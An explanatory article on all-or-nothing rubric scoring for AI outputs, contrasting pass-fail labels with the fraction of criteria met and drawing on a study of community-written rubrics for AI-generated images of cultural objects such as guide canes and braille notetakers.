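# All-or-nothing rubric scoring: turning judgements on separate criteria into one pass-fail label, and what the label hides

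## What is all-or-nothing rubric scoring?

All-or-nothing rubric scoring turns several yes-or-no judgements about one item into a single pass-or-fail label. A grader lists the requirements for an item, such as an essay, a chatbot's answer or an AI-generated picture, then checks the item against each requirement and passes it only if it meets them all. An item that misses one requirement gets the same failing label as an item that misses every one. The method is common in testing AI systems, whose outputs often have no single right answer to check against.

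### Rubrics and criteria

The list of requirements is called a rubric. Rubrics come from educational measurement, where graders wrote them to make explicit what they would otherwise have judged by feel. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for large language models (AI systems that produce text), defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria, each of which a judge can check independently of the rest.

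The survey sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the judgement. A holistic rubric yields one overall grade. An analytic rubric gives separate scores for different dimensions of quality, such as clarity and accuracy. An atomic rubric goes further and reduces every criterion to a statement that is either true or false of the item, for instance that a cane in a picture has a tip at the bottom. All-or-nothing scoring uses atomic rubrics.

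Researchers use different terms for a single criterion. *LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents that write research reports, calls each one a "rubric", so its 4,014 rubrics are 4,014 criteria spread over 203 tasks. Other researchers write "constraint" or "checklist item".

A person or a machine can apply a rubric. An ordinary program can check simple criteria, for example by counting words or looking for a required phrase. For criteria about tone, or about what a picture shows, researchers often use a model judge, an AI model that receives the item together with the criteria and answers yes or no to each. Many tests use both. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models follow instructions, includes one set of tasks with 10,003 criteria in all. Programs decide 2,044 of them and a model judge decides the other 7,959. The method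 of combining the answers into one label is the same whether a person, a program or a model judge supplies them.

### From a row of answers to one label

A completed rubric is a list of yes-or-no answers, one for each criterion. The aggregation rule combines these answers into one score or label. This rule is separate from the criteria. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026), which describes software for rubric scoring, treats the steps that combine criteria as "an execution policy rather than additional criteria". Two people can agree on the criteria and on whether an item meets each one, but still reach different verdicts because they combine the answers differently.

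Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give a small case. Someone asks how to get to campus. Answer A offers walking or the bus and mentions the cost. Answer B recommends one option in a few words. The rubric has four criteria:

- the answer names two travel options;
- it mentions travel cost;
- it selects one option;
- it uses at most 12 words.

Answer A meets the top two of the four criteria and misses the others, and answer B does the reverse. If the top two criteria carry a weight of 0.35 each and the bottom two 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin. If all four criteria count equally, the answers tie at one half. If an answer must meet all four, both fail. The result changes with the scoring rule, even though the answers and criteria stay the same.

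If a rubric doesn't include a rule for combining its criteria, whoever applies it has to supply one, and may not say so. Pan and colleagues gave the language model GPT-6.1-sol pairs of texts on which the criteria conflicted, without saying how to trade the criteria off. In 29.8% of 400 presentations, the model did not state the extra assumption its choice of winner depended on.

Two rules matter most for what follows. Let a rubric have $n$ criteria, and let $x_i = 1$ if the item meets criterion $i$ and $x_i = 0$ if it does not. The all-or-nothing label is the product of these numbers:

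$$L = x_1 \times x_2 \times \cdots \times x_n = \min(x_1, \ldots, x_n)$$

A single zero makes the product zero. The minimum gives the same result, because it is 1 only when every score is 1. In logic this is the conjunction, or "and", of all the criteria, so the rule is also called "conjunctive".

The fraction met is the mean of the same numbers:

$$F = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + \cdots + x_n}{n}$$

*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026), a paper on training language models with rubrics, defines the same pair under the names "All-or-Nothing Metric" and "Constraint Satisfaction Rate". The label $L$ is 1 when $F$ equals 1, and 0 otherwise, so $L$ is never larger than $F$. Over a collection of items, the pass rate (the share of items with label 1) therefore can never exceed the average fraction met, and is usually well below it.

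Scoring by the fraction of criteria met is compensatory, meaning that success on one criterion can make up for failure on another. All-or-nothing scoring is non-compensatory because one missed criterion results in a fail, regardless of how many others are met.

### One cane, seven criteria

A guide cane is a mobility aid that blind and low-vision people hold diagonally across the body to detect obstacles. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, a study of six cultural objects, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) drew up a seven-criterion rubric for images of guide canes after workshops with blind and low-vision people in the UK. Of three hypothetical pictures, the first shows a straight white cane with nothing wrong, the second shows the same cane with a curved handle, and the third shows a waist-high brown wooden walking stick with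 a crook handle and a rubber tip.

| Criterion | Straight white cane | White cane, curved handle | Brown wooden walking stick |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deformed canes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No curved handles | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaped like a long (5-foot) stick | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| White sections on the body | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tip at the bottom | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No wooden walking sticks | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No candy-cane stripes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
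| **Fraction met** | 7/7 | 6/7 | 3/7 |
| **All-or-nothing label** | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Several criteria each forbid a feature, and a picture meets such a criterion if it lacks that feature. So the walking stick earns a point for having no candy-cane stripes.

The white cane with the curved handle has a fraction met of 6/7, about 0.86, but its label is 1 × 0 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0. The walking stick has a fraction met of 3/7, about 0.43, and its label is also 0. They get the same label even though the first picture shows roughly the right object with a wrong part and the second shows a different object. That difference mattered to the people in the workshops, who explained that walking sticks are mostly used by sighted people and that pictures which confuse them with white canes fail to convey the material culture of blindness.

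The fraction of criteria met distinguishes these two pictures, but it shows only how many criteria a picture misses, not which ones. A white cane without a tip also scores 6/7, and so does a white cane with candy-cane stripes.

### Where researchers use these rules

Researchers currently use both rules to test image generators. *Qwen-Image-Agent* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, with 730 image requests and 1,801 checklist items. A model judge checks each image against the checklist for its request, and the paper reports both the all-or-nothing pass rate and the average fraction of items met. Mind-Bench, a 500-prompt image benchmark described in *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (2026), also passes an image only if it meets every item on its checklist.

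The choice between the two rules can reverse a ranking. One part of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark tests whether a system carries earlier context over into later images. On this part, their own system, Qwen-Image-Agent, meets 73.6% of checklist items on average, against 72.0% for Google's Nano Banana Pro. But Nano Banana Pro has the higher pass rate, 52.0% against 49.0%, because its misses fell on fewer images, even though it missed a slightly larger share of items on average. The margins are narrow, but the same pattern can reverse the ranking of other systems.

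In tests of instruction-following the gap between the rules can be wide. Xu and colleagues ran 14 language models on tasks that set requirements such as keeping to a persona or staying within a scope. On average the models met 90.6% of the single criteria. Under the all-or-nothing rule, though, the models passed between 53.0% and 76.5% of the tasks. A task has 6.8 criteria on average, and one miss is enough to fail it. (The 90.6% is a pooled figure, the share met among all criteria from all tasks. Zhang and colleagues instead work out the fraction for each image and then average over images. The two methods agree when every rubric has the same length, and otherwise long rubrics count for more in the pooled figure.)

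Other benchmarks give weighted partial credit. *WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks each image prompt into 2 to 20 yes-or-no questions, each with its own weight. An image's score is the weighted fraction of questions it passes, from 0 to 1, and the benchmark score is the average over prompts. An image with one fault therefore loses only part of its credit.

### The rule as part of the definition

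It is tempting to think of the aggregation rule as bookkeeping, a step that comes after the real decisions about what to look for. Measurement theory puts it much earlier. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper arguing that the evaluation of generative AI is a measurement problem of the kind social scientists have long faced, adapt a framework that Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. It suits abstract ideas such as democracy or cultural appropriateness, which nobody can observe directly. Measuring such an idea takes three stages:

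1. **Defining the concept** (systematization). Researchers narrow a broad idea into an explicit definition. They choose observable features that bear on it, called indicators, and specify how the values of the indicators together yield a measurement.
2. **Building the instrument** (operationalization). They produce the practical means of measuring: instructions for human annotators, prompts for a model judge, a procedure for combining the answers.
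3. **Applying it** (application). They use the instrument on actual data and obtain measurements.

Wallach and colleagues also call for checks on whether the instrument and its results are valid. After these checks, researchers may have to return to an earlier stage.

The first stage defines how the indicators combine, and the procedure built in the second stage has to match that definition. Wallach and colleagues give the example of text that demeans social groups. The indicators are counts of certain patterns in the text, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and the sum of the counts gives the extent of demeaning text. Suppose an all-or-nothing rule replaced the sum, so that a text passed only if every count was zero. The patterns and counts would stay the same, but the result would measure whether demeaning text is present, not its extent. A text with one such comparison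 and a text with thirty would both fail. That may be right for a filter that must let nothing through, but it would be useless for tracking whether a system is improving.

For the guide cane, the first stage produces the seven criteria and a rule for combining them. The second produces something usable, such as a rubric for a trained person or a prompt for a model judge. The third produces labels on images. If the rule is all-or-nothing, each criterion is necessary, so a picture of a cane with a curved handle is not an appropriate picture of a guide cane, however good the rest of it is. The seven criteria are also jointly sufficient, so a picture that meets them all is appropriate whatever else it contains. This second condition is easy to overlook. Liang and colleagues warn that an image can satisfy every separate question about it and still look unnatural or illogical as a whole, so they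 run a second, overall assessment alongside their checklist.

If the score is instead the fraction of criteria met, appropriateness comes in degrees, in equal steps of one seventh, and a missing cane tip lowers a picture's score as much as candy-cane stripes do. A blind cane user might accept all seven criteria, agree with every yes and no in the table above, and still reject either definition. That objection would be about what "appropriate" means, and a cane user is better placed to raise it than whoever writes the scoring code.

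## How did one study label images of cultural objects this way?

Johnson and colleagues wanted people from outside the AI industry to help define what an evaluation measures, instead of only grading images at the end. The participants helped define the concept, which is the first stage of measurement, but the researchers chose the rule for combining the criteria.

### Three communities and six objects

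The team, most of them at Microsoft Research, worked with blind and low-vision people in the UK and with current and former residents of Tamil Nadu and Kerala, two states in South India. Some of the researchers belong to these communities, and they guided the choice of two objects for each community. Each Indian object is particular to one state, and someone from Tamil Nadu may well not know Kerala's racing boat, so the team held separate workshops for each state.

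| Object | Community | What it is | Criteria | One of the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | Blind and low-vision people, UK | Mobility aid | 7 | A tip at the bottom |
| Braille notetaker | Blind and low-vision people, UK | Electronic device for writing and reading notes in braille | 9 | Braille in cells of two columns and three or four rows |
| Pallanguzhi | Tamil Nadu | Board game for two, played with shells or seeds in rows of pits | 8 | Circular, evenly spaced pits |
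| Mridangam | Tamil Nadu | Double-headed drum of South Indian classical music | 9 | A raised black circle in the middle of both heads |
| Kasavu saree | Kerala | Handwoven off-white garment with a gold border | 5 | Visible pleats and drape |
| Chundan Vallam | Kerala | Long "snake boat", raced at festivals | 10 | A straight, pointed stern angled slightly upward |

### From remarks to criteria

The workshops ran from December 2024 to April 2025 and had 27 participants: ten in the UK, nine from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Most of the pictures they discussed came from two image generators, Stable Diffusion 3 and DALL·E 3. The researchers added some real photographs, partly because a picture of a notetaker with a correct keyboard was easier to find than to generate.

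In the UK, each blind or low-vision participant brought a partner, usually a sighted friend or relative, and each pair had its own session. The facilitator read out a description of every picture, and the partner could add what the description left out. The pair imagined advising a media company and decided whether the company could show the picture or should never show it. The Indian participants met in groups of four or five and looked at 16 images of one object. They rated the images individually before discussing them, choosing from three answers: can be shown, needs improvement, or cannot be shown.

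The researchers then sorted the participants' remarks into visual features and the reasons those features mattered to them. They turned the features into yes-or-no criteria and the reasons into themes for grouping the criteria. Two themes came up in all three communities. One is whether the object could function. For example, the leather straps along a Mridangam matter because players use them to tune the drum. The other is whether the object has the features that distinguish it from similar things. As one participant said, "if it's not white with a gold border, then it's just a saree".

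The researchers excluded features that participants strongly disagreed on or consistently treated as less essential. That left 48 criteria across the six rubrics.

Some preferences were lost in the conversion to a rubric. Braille notetakers commonly have either a braille keyboard or a QWERTY one. Blind participants consistently preferred to see the braille keyboard, which emphasises touch, but the criterion accepts both. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a feature is either required or doesn't count, so the rubric cannot record a preference for one version over another.

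Some of the 48 criteria combine several requirements. One Mridangam criterion requires a drum that is long, barrel-shaped, tapered at both ends and double-headed, with one end slightly larger than the other. Splitting it into five criteria would change the fraction met for many pictures but wouldn't change any all-or-nothing label, because a product of ones and zeros is the same however the factors are grouped.

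For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that takes both text and images, to write its own rubric for each object. The saree rubric came close to the community's. The notetaker rubric required a screen, which a blind reader can't use and many notetakers don't have. The cane rubric required a red band near the bottom, although the researchers had learned in the workshops that red tape often signals that the user is deafblind. Under all-or-nothing scoring, that one wrong criterion would fail every accurate picture of a plain white cane, even if the other criteria were right.

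### Why the researchers required every criterion

Johnson and colleagues say they used the all-or-nothing rule because it is simple to calculate and its result is directly comparable with participants' judgements. Participants decide whether the company can show a picture, and the label is also a single yes-or-no answer about the whole picture, so the researchers can check one against the other.

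Both reasons are sound, but other rules would satisfy them too. The fraction of criteria met is about as easy to calculate, and a rule that passed any cane with at least six of the seven criteria would also give a yes or a no. The comparison was also direct only in the UK. For the Indian workshops, the researchers had to reduce three possible answers to two, and they counted "needs improvement" as appropriate. A participant who wanted one thing in a picture fixed therefore counted as accepting it, even though the rubric fails a picture with one thing wrong.

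A better argument for the rule is that the researchers kept as criteria only the features that participants agreed were most essential to each object. If those features really are essential, it is reasonable to fail a picture that lacks one of them.

The researchers acknowledge a limit themselves. The final labels, they write, "do not capture the subjective and contested nature of cultural representation".

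### Scoring 300 new images

The workshop pictures had already shaped the rubrics, so the researchers generated a new set. They made ten images of each object with each of five image generators, for a total of 50 images per object and 300 in all. The generators were DALL·E 3 and GPT Image-1 from OpenAI, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large from Stability AI, and Flux.1 Dev from Black Forest Labs.

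The researchers gave the two OpenAI models short prompts, such as "a photo of a guide cane", which DALL·E 3 expands automatically. The other three generators did badly with short prompts. Stable Diffusion 3, for example, produced pictures of food and buildings when asked for a Chundan Vallam. So the researchers gave those three longer descriptions, and for the Indian objects they used descriptions that DALL·E 3 had written.

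Some of these descriptions clash with the rubrics. The researchers' example for the saree describes one "neatly folded" on a table, but the rubric requires visible pleats and drape. Their example for the boat describes "intricate carvings", but the rubric requires a plain bow. A generator could therefore fail a criterion by following its prompt. This makes the comparison between generators less reliable than it looks, although it can't explain the poor results for guide canes, where the longer prompt correctly described a lightweight aluminium cane.

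For each object, the researcher who had run the workshops and led the writing of the rubric scored all 50 images by hand. The team chose this researcher for knowing what participants had meant by each criterion. GPT-4o then scored the same images. The researchers gave it the criteria, grouped by theme, and told it to score each one 1 or 0 and to give an overall 1 only if every criterion had received a 1. Because GPT-4o's answers vary from run to run, they ran it five times on each image and averaged the results. It passed more images than the human scorers did for five of the six objects.

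These are the pass rates from the human scoring:

| Object | GPT Image-1 | DALL·E 3 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Flux.1 Dev | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 90% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| Braille notetaker | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Pallanguzhi | 80% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| Mridangam | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Kasavu saree | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
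| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Of the 300 images, 44 passed, or about 15%. GPT Image-1, the newest of the five generators, made 29 of those 44. Without it, the pass rate would be about 6%. Flux.1 Dev produced no passing images.

Each pass rate for one generator and one object is based on only ten images, so a single image changes it by ten percentage points. A generator that gets an object right one time in five will still fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time, so a zero in the table doesn't show that the generator can never draw that object. GPT Image-1's overall lead is much better supported, since it passed on 29 of its 60 images and the other four generators together passed on 15 of 240.

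Pass rates under this rule depend on how hard the individual criteria are as well as how many there are. Each extra criterion gives an image another chance to fail, and the boat, which has the longest rubric, had no passes. But the saree has the shortest rubric, with five criteria, and only 12% of its images passed.

### Small decisions that move the label

Scorers soon meet cases that a rubric's criteria don't settle. Suppose the rubric requires a cane to have a tip, and a picture shows a straight white cane but cuts off its lower end. When Johnson and colleagues scored the workshop images, they counted a feature they could not see as met, because such an image might still be a valid depiction. If the cane is otherwise correct, this choice gives it a fraction met of 7/7 and a label of 1. Counting the tip as unmet would give it 6/7 and a label of 0.

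For the new images, GPT-4o was prompted only to judge whether the image met each criterion. The prompt included no instructions about features outside the frame, so how to handle them was left to the model.

The Chundan Vallam rubric also has criteria that can be met by default. Six of its ten criteria are about the oarsmen, who must, for example, sit in pairs and face the stern. Each of the six counts as met if the picture shows no oarsmen. A picture of an empty boat can therefore fail on only four criteria, while a picture with a crew can fail on any of the ten. The participants from Kerala had agreed that pictures should include the Amarakaran, the oarsman who stands and directs the others, but a picture fails for lacking him only if it shows other oarsmen.

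A reasonable alternative is to drop the six criteria whenever they don't apply. This doesn't affect the all-or-nothing label, because multiplying by six extra ones has no effect, but it can greatly change the fraction of criteria met. For example, an empty boat that meets two of the four remaining criteria scores 8/10 if the six count as met and 2/4 if they are dropped, though its label is 0 either way. Counting the six as met by default didn't affect the published pass rate for the boat, which was zero, but with a better image generator, a developer could raise the pass rate by leaving out the crew.

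Other criteria can't be verified from a picture. A Mridangam must have a jackwood body and heads of goat, cow or buffalo skin, and a Pallanguzhi board must be teakwood. The scorer has to guess from how the surface looks, and under this rule that one guess can fail an image that meets every other criterion.

The labels also depended on how scorers read the wording of the criteria. The researchers had a colleague who had not taken part in the workshops rescore the images. This colleague read "sections that are a white color" as requiring at least two white sections on a guide cane, when the person who wrote the criterion had meant any white section at all. There were other differences of this kind, and the two scorers gave different final labels to 18 of the 50 canes. For each of the other five objects, they disagreed on between zero and six images. The 40% pass rate for canes therefore depends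 a good deal on who did the scoring, even though both scorers used the same seven criteria.

### How current the figures are

The image generators in the study date from 2023 to 2025, and GPT-4o from 2024. OpenAI has since superseded GPT Image-1 with newer versions, including one announced in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) on 4 November 2026. The pass rates illustrate how the all-or-nothing rule behaves, not how well current systems perform. Pass rates today are probably higher, since the newest generator in the study did best by a wide margin, but no one appears to have published scores for newer models on the six objects.

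*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), from a later project involving Microsoft Research, cites the rubric study and notes the work that researchers had to do to translate community knowledge into criteria. It covers three disability organisations, one of blind people in Kenya and two of people with dwarfism. It still uses GPT Image-1 and a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, along with Google's Imagen 4 Ultra. A representative of each community rates every image as a whole, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good), instead of using a checklist. These ratings then train a model to score further images.

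The researchers chose a single overall rating because the representatives found it hard to judge separate aspects of an image consistently. The Kenyan representative would rate a picture highly if it respectfully showed a blind learner using a braille device hands-on in an inclusive Kenyan classroom, even if the device was drawn imperfectly. The same picture would fail under a rubric that required a correct device.

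## What does the single label leave out?

Johnson and colleagues scored 300 images by hand and labelled 256 of them 0. That label doesn't show which criteria an image missed, or how many. If the old and new versions of an image generator both still get something wrong, the label also doesn't show whether the new version came closer to a correct image.

A rubric of seven yes-or-no criteria, like the one for the guide cane, allows 2⁷ = 128 combinations of answers. Only the combination that meets all seven criteria passes, and the other 127 fail. The fraction of criteria met sorts the same combinations into eight levels, from 0/7 to 7/7. The rubric for the Chundan Vallam, a racing boat, has ten criteria, so 1,023 combinations get the same failing label.

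### Which criterion failed

DALL·E 3 and Flux.1 Dev both had a 0% pass rate on the braille notetaker, but they made different mistakes. Four of DALL·E 3's ten pictures showed a laptop-shaped device with a screen, a mistake no other generator made. Flux.1 Dev's mistakes included leaving out the braille and leaving out the keys a blind person would write with.

GPT Image-1 did better, and its remaining mistakes were narrower. All six of its failed notetakers had dots that don't form valid braille cells. Most of its failed Mridangams had decorative patterns on a drum body that should be plain. Its sarees had the right colour and material, but some didn't show the pleats and drape. A developer who saw only the pass rates for these objects (40%, 50% and 30%) wouldn't know what to work on.

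Judgements on separate criteria can also indicate problems with the rubric itself. Only 38% of the saree pictures met the requirement for crisp cotton, another material that nobody can verify from a picture. The low rate could reflect the scorer's guesses as much as the generators' mistakes. Someone who sees only the final labels can't see that rate, and so has no reason to check the requirement.

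### How many criteria failed

For each object, Johnson and colleagues published the share of its 50 images that met each criterion. The average of these shares across a rubric is the mean fraction of criteria met. The shares can also be used to calculate how many criteria a failing image missed on average. For example, the 50 cane images had 59 misses in total. The 20 that passed had none, so the other 30 missed about two criteria each.

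| Object | Criteria | Mean fraction met | Pass rate | Average number missed by a failing image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 7 | 83% | 40% | 2.0 |
| Braille notetaker | 9 | 72% | 8% | 2.7 |
| Chundan Vallam | 10 | 68% | 0% | 3.2 |
| Pallanguzhi | 8 | 67% | 18% | 3.2 |
| Kasavu saree | 5 | 59% | 12% | 2.3 |
| Mridangam | 9 | 27% | 10% | 7.3 |

The notetaker and the Mridangam, a drum, make the most direct comparison because both rubrics have nine criteria. Their pass rates are almost the same, at four and five images out of 50. But the failed notetakers missed fewer than three criteria on average, and most were recognisable attempts at the device. The failed drums missed more than seven on average, and most had almost nothing right.

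The two rules also rank the objects differently. The notetaker comes second by fraction met and fifth by pass rate. The Chundan Vallam scored 68% on fraction met and the Mridangam 27%, but five Mridangams passed and no Chundan Vallam did.

The boat's 68% may be misleadingly high, because empty boats meet the six criteria about oarsmen by default, and the published figures don't separate empty boats from boats with a correct crew. On the four criteria about the boat itself, the average is only 37%. That would put the boat below the Pallanguzhi board and the saree but still above the Mridangam, so the reversal between the boat and the Mridangam doesn't depend on criteria met by default.

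Easy criteria can inflate the fraction met in any rubric. All 50 canes met the criteria of having white sections and not being a wooden walking stick. Without those two criteria, the mean fraction met for canes would fall from 83% to 76%, but the pass rate would stay at 40%. The six rubrics differ in length and difficulty, so small gaps in the third column of the table mean little.

When researchers compare AI systems on the same tasks, scoring by pass-fail label instead of by separate criteria rarely seems to change a system's rank by much. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), a study of language models given several instructions at once, the models had the same ranking by how many instructions they followed as by how many of their responses followed every instruction. *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on everyday digital work, has a looser pass rule that requires an overall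 score of at least 85% and at least 3 out of 5 on every part of the rubric. Its rankings by pass rate and by mean score have a correlation of 0.90, but Qwen Code running the model GPT-6 Sol ranks seventeenth by mean score and eighth by pass rate.

### The deciding criterion

A pass rate can't be higher than the share of images that meet the hardest criterion. For the Chundan Vallam, that criterion is the straight, pointed stern, and only one of the 50 boats had it. That criterion alone capped the pass rate at 2%, and the one boat with a correct stern failed another criterion, so none passed.

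Valid braille also almost decides the label for the notetaker. Only five of the 50 pictures had it, and four of those passed. Only 34% of the pictures showed the right keyboard, but even if all of them did, the pass rate would rise from 8% to at most 10%.

For Pallanguzhi, a single criterion accounts for every label. The playing pieces must be cowrie shells or tamarind seeds. Nine of the 50 boards met this requirement, and nine passed. Since a board can't pass without the right pieces, these must be the same nine boards. A scorer who ignored the other seven criteria would have produced the same 50 labels. Of the 50 boards, 46% didn't look like teakwood and 32% were the wrong shape. These and other faults didn't change any labels, because every board that had one also had the wrong pieces.

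In this batch, the Pallanguzhi pass rate in effect measures how often generators draw the right shells or seeds. That may matter a great deal to people who play the game, but a reader who sees "18% appropriate" would probably think it reflected a broader judgement.

The guide cane has no criterion like this. Its hardest requirement was that the handle not be curved, and 58% of the pictures met it, but only 40% passed overall. The remaining failures were canes that were the wrong length, had decorative stripes or were deformed.

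### What the criteria can predict about the pass rate

The ceiling set by the hardest criterion is half of a general result. Let $p_i$ be the share of images that meet criterion $i$, and let $P$ be the pass rate. Then

$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)\right)\;\leq\; P \;\leq\; \min(p_1,\ldots,p_n)$$

The upper limit holds because every passing image has to meet the hardest criterion. The lower limit comes from adding up the failure rates for each criterion. Every failing image misses at least one criterion, so the share of images that fail can't exceed that sum, and it equals the sum only if no image misses more than one.

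Suppose a rubric has ten criteria and 97% of images meet each one. The failure rates add up to 30%, so the share of images that pass all ten must be between 70% and 97%. The exact share depends on whether the failures are concentrated in the same few images or spread across many, which can't be determined from the rates for each criterion.

If the misses were independent, so that missing one criterion made an image neither more nor less likely to miss another, the pass rate would be the product of the rates:

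$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

In the example, this gives 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. For the cultural objects, we can compare the product with what the scorers found. The lower limit isn't useful here because it is zero, as the failure rates for each of the six objects add up to more than 100%.

| Object | Hardest criterion | Upper limit | Product of the rates | Actual pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
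| Guide cane | No curved handle | 58% | 24% | 40% |
| Braille notetaker | Valid braille cells | 10% | 1.2% | 8% |
| Pallanguzhi | Shells or seeds as pieces | 18% | 1.9% | 18% |
| Mridangam | Black circles on both heads (two criteria) | 20% | 0.0007% | 10% |
| Kasavu saree | Visible pleats and drape | 24% | 4.1% | 12% |
| Chundan Vallam | Straight, pointed stern | 2% | 0.1% | 0% |

If misses on the seven criteria were independent, about 12 of the 50 canes would have passed. Twenty passed, so the misses cluster in the same images. The pass rates for handle and length alone multiply to 39%, which is already below the 40% of canes that met all seven criteria.

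The Mridangam is the extreme case. If the criteria were independent, about seven images in a million would pass, but five of the 50 did. This is because the batch mixes generators. All ten of GPT Image-1's drums had the black circles, and none of the other 40 did. If GPT Image-1's five failures missed only the rule against patterns, their main fault, then the other 40 drums met about one criterion in nine on average. The batch would then combine ten nearly correct drums with 40 that are wrong in almost every respect, and the 27% average would describe neither group.

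Clustering can also come from the criteria themselves. Two of the Mridangam criteria concern the black circles, one requiring them and the other comparing their sizes, so a drum without circles misses both. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports correlations between 0.45 and 0.74 among scores on five criteria across 210 written attempts by AI agents, which suggests that the rubric measures two or three underlying qualities. Despite this overlap, three of the five criteria still mattered, mainly because they blocked acceptance of work near the cut-off.

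Misses on different criteria can also tend to occur in different outputs, which lowers the pass rate. In *Correlation-Weighted Multi-Reward Optimization for Compositional Generation*, Wi, Kim and Kim (2026) made ten images from each prompt and checked which requested features appeared together. For some pairs, getting one feature right made the other less likely. In their example, training a generator to get a grey colour right often leads it to leave out a spider or some hammers. In existing generators, such conflicts became more common as prompts asked for more features. Every image may then have most of the requested features, while hardly any has all of them.

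### Improvement that doesn't reach a pass

A generator can improve for years without its pass rate changing much. *ConceptMix* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an image benchmark that shows this well because it scores the same pictures in two ways. Each prompt asks for one object plus $k$ further concepts, such as a colour, a number, a texture or a position. A model judge answers one yes-or-no question about each of the $k+1$ concepts. The benchmark's "full-mark score" is the pass rate, the share of pictures that meet every concept, and its "concept fraction score" is the average fraction of concepts met.

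Wi and colleagues ran the benchmark on a range of older and newer generators, with an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, as the judge. These are four of their results at $k=7$, where each prompt contains eight concepts:

| Generator | Average concepts correct, out of 8 | Full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 2.8 | 0.0% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 4.0 | 0.5% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 5.3 | 3.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 6.4 | 17.5% |

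Each model gets a little over one more concept right than the model in the row above, but the full-mark score rises by half a point, then by about three points, then by about fourteen. Someone who looked only at full marks would conclude that Stable Diffusion XL had barely improved on v1.4, and that Qwen-Image was a sudden, large improvement.

The stricter measure can still be useful, though, because it separates strong generators more clearly. Wu and colleagues wanted a benchmark that separates generators with similar scores on older tests, and they found that the gaps between models widened as prompts grew harder. The table shows the same effect among strong generators, where Qwen-Image gets about a fifth more concepts right than FLUX.1-dev but earns full marks almost five times as often. Weak generators are harder to tell apart because they all score near zero. In Wu and colleagues' tests,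 Stable Diffusion v1.4 was already close to zero at $k=3$.

The two measures can also rank different generators first. Wi and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with a method that gives extra weight to concepts that tend to clash. At $k=7$, their version earned full marks on 18.8% of images, ahead of Qwen-Image's 17.5%, but got 78.8% of concepts right against Qwen-Image's 79.4%. The difference in concepts is tiny, but the pattern fits the method's purpose of getting all the requested concepts into the same picture.

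### Longer rubrics, lower pass rates

ConceptMix varies the number of concepts, so it also shows how the pass rate changes as a rubric grows. The table gives Wi and colleagues' results for Qwen-Image at every level. Its last column raises the fraction of concepts correct to the power of the number of concepts, which is the pass rate the product rule predicts if all concepts are equally hard and misses are independent.

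| $k$ | Concepts | Fraction of concepts correct | Full marks | Predicted full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 7 | 8 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Qwen-Image gets somewhat worse at each concept when a prompt contains more of them. From the shortest prompts to the longest, the fraction of concepts correct falls from 0.91 to 0.79, while the pass rate, which requires every concept to be correct, falls from 0.82 to 0.17. Even if the fraction of concepts correct had stayed at 0.91, the extra requirements alone would have cut the predicted pass rate nearly in half, to 0.45 for eight concepts.

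The prediction is close at every level, though slightly low for the longer prompts. One likely reason is that correct concepts cluster in the easier prompts. This clustering is mild compared with the cultural objects, where the product was often far too low.

Text shows the same pattern. *When Instructions Multiply* reports that as the number of instructions in a prompt grows, the share of responses that follow all of them falls steadily, while the share of individual instructions followed changes much less.

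Selecting the best of many pictures raises the curve but doesn't flatten it. Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation*, had Qwen-Image make 16 pictures for each prompt and used another model to pick the best one. Full marks still fell from 92.8% at $k=1$ to 49.6% at $k=7$. Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image, with 12 pictures each, fell from about 94% to 55% and 51%. (These figures aren't comparable with the 17% above, which is an average over all the pictures and comes from a different judge.)

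A longer rubric can also make a modest improvement on each criterion look large. When Jaiswal and colleagues let Qwen-Image correct its pictures step by step, at the same computing budget, the share earning full marks rose by 3.7 percentage points at $k=1$ and by 16.9 points at $k=7$, where eight concepts must all be right. If the concepts were independent and equally hard, the 16.9-point gain would correspond to a rise from about 92% to 95% in the chance of getting each one right.

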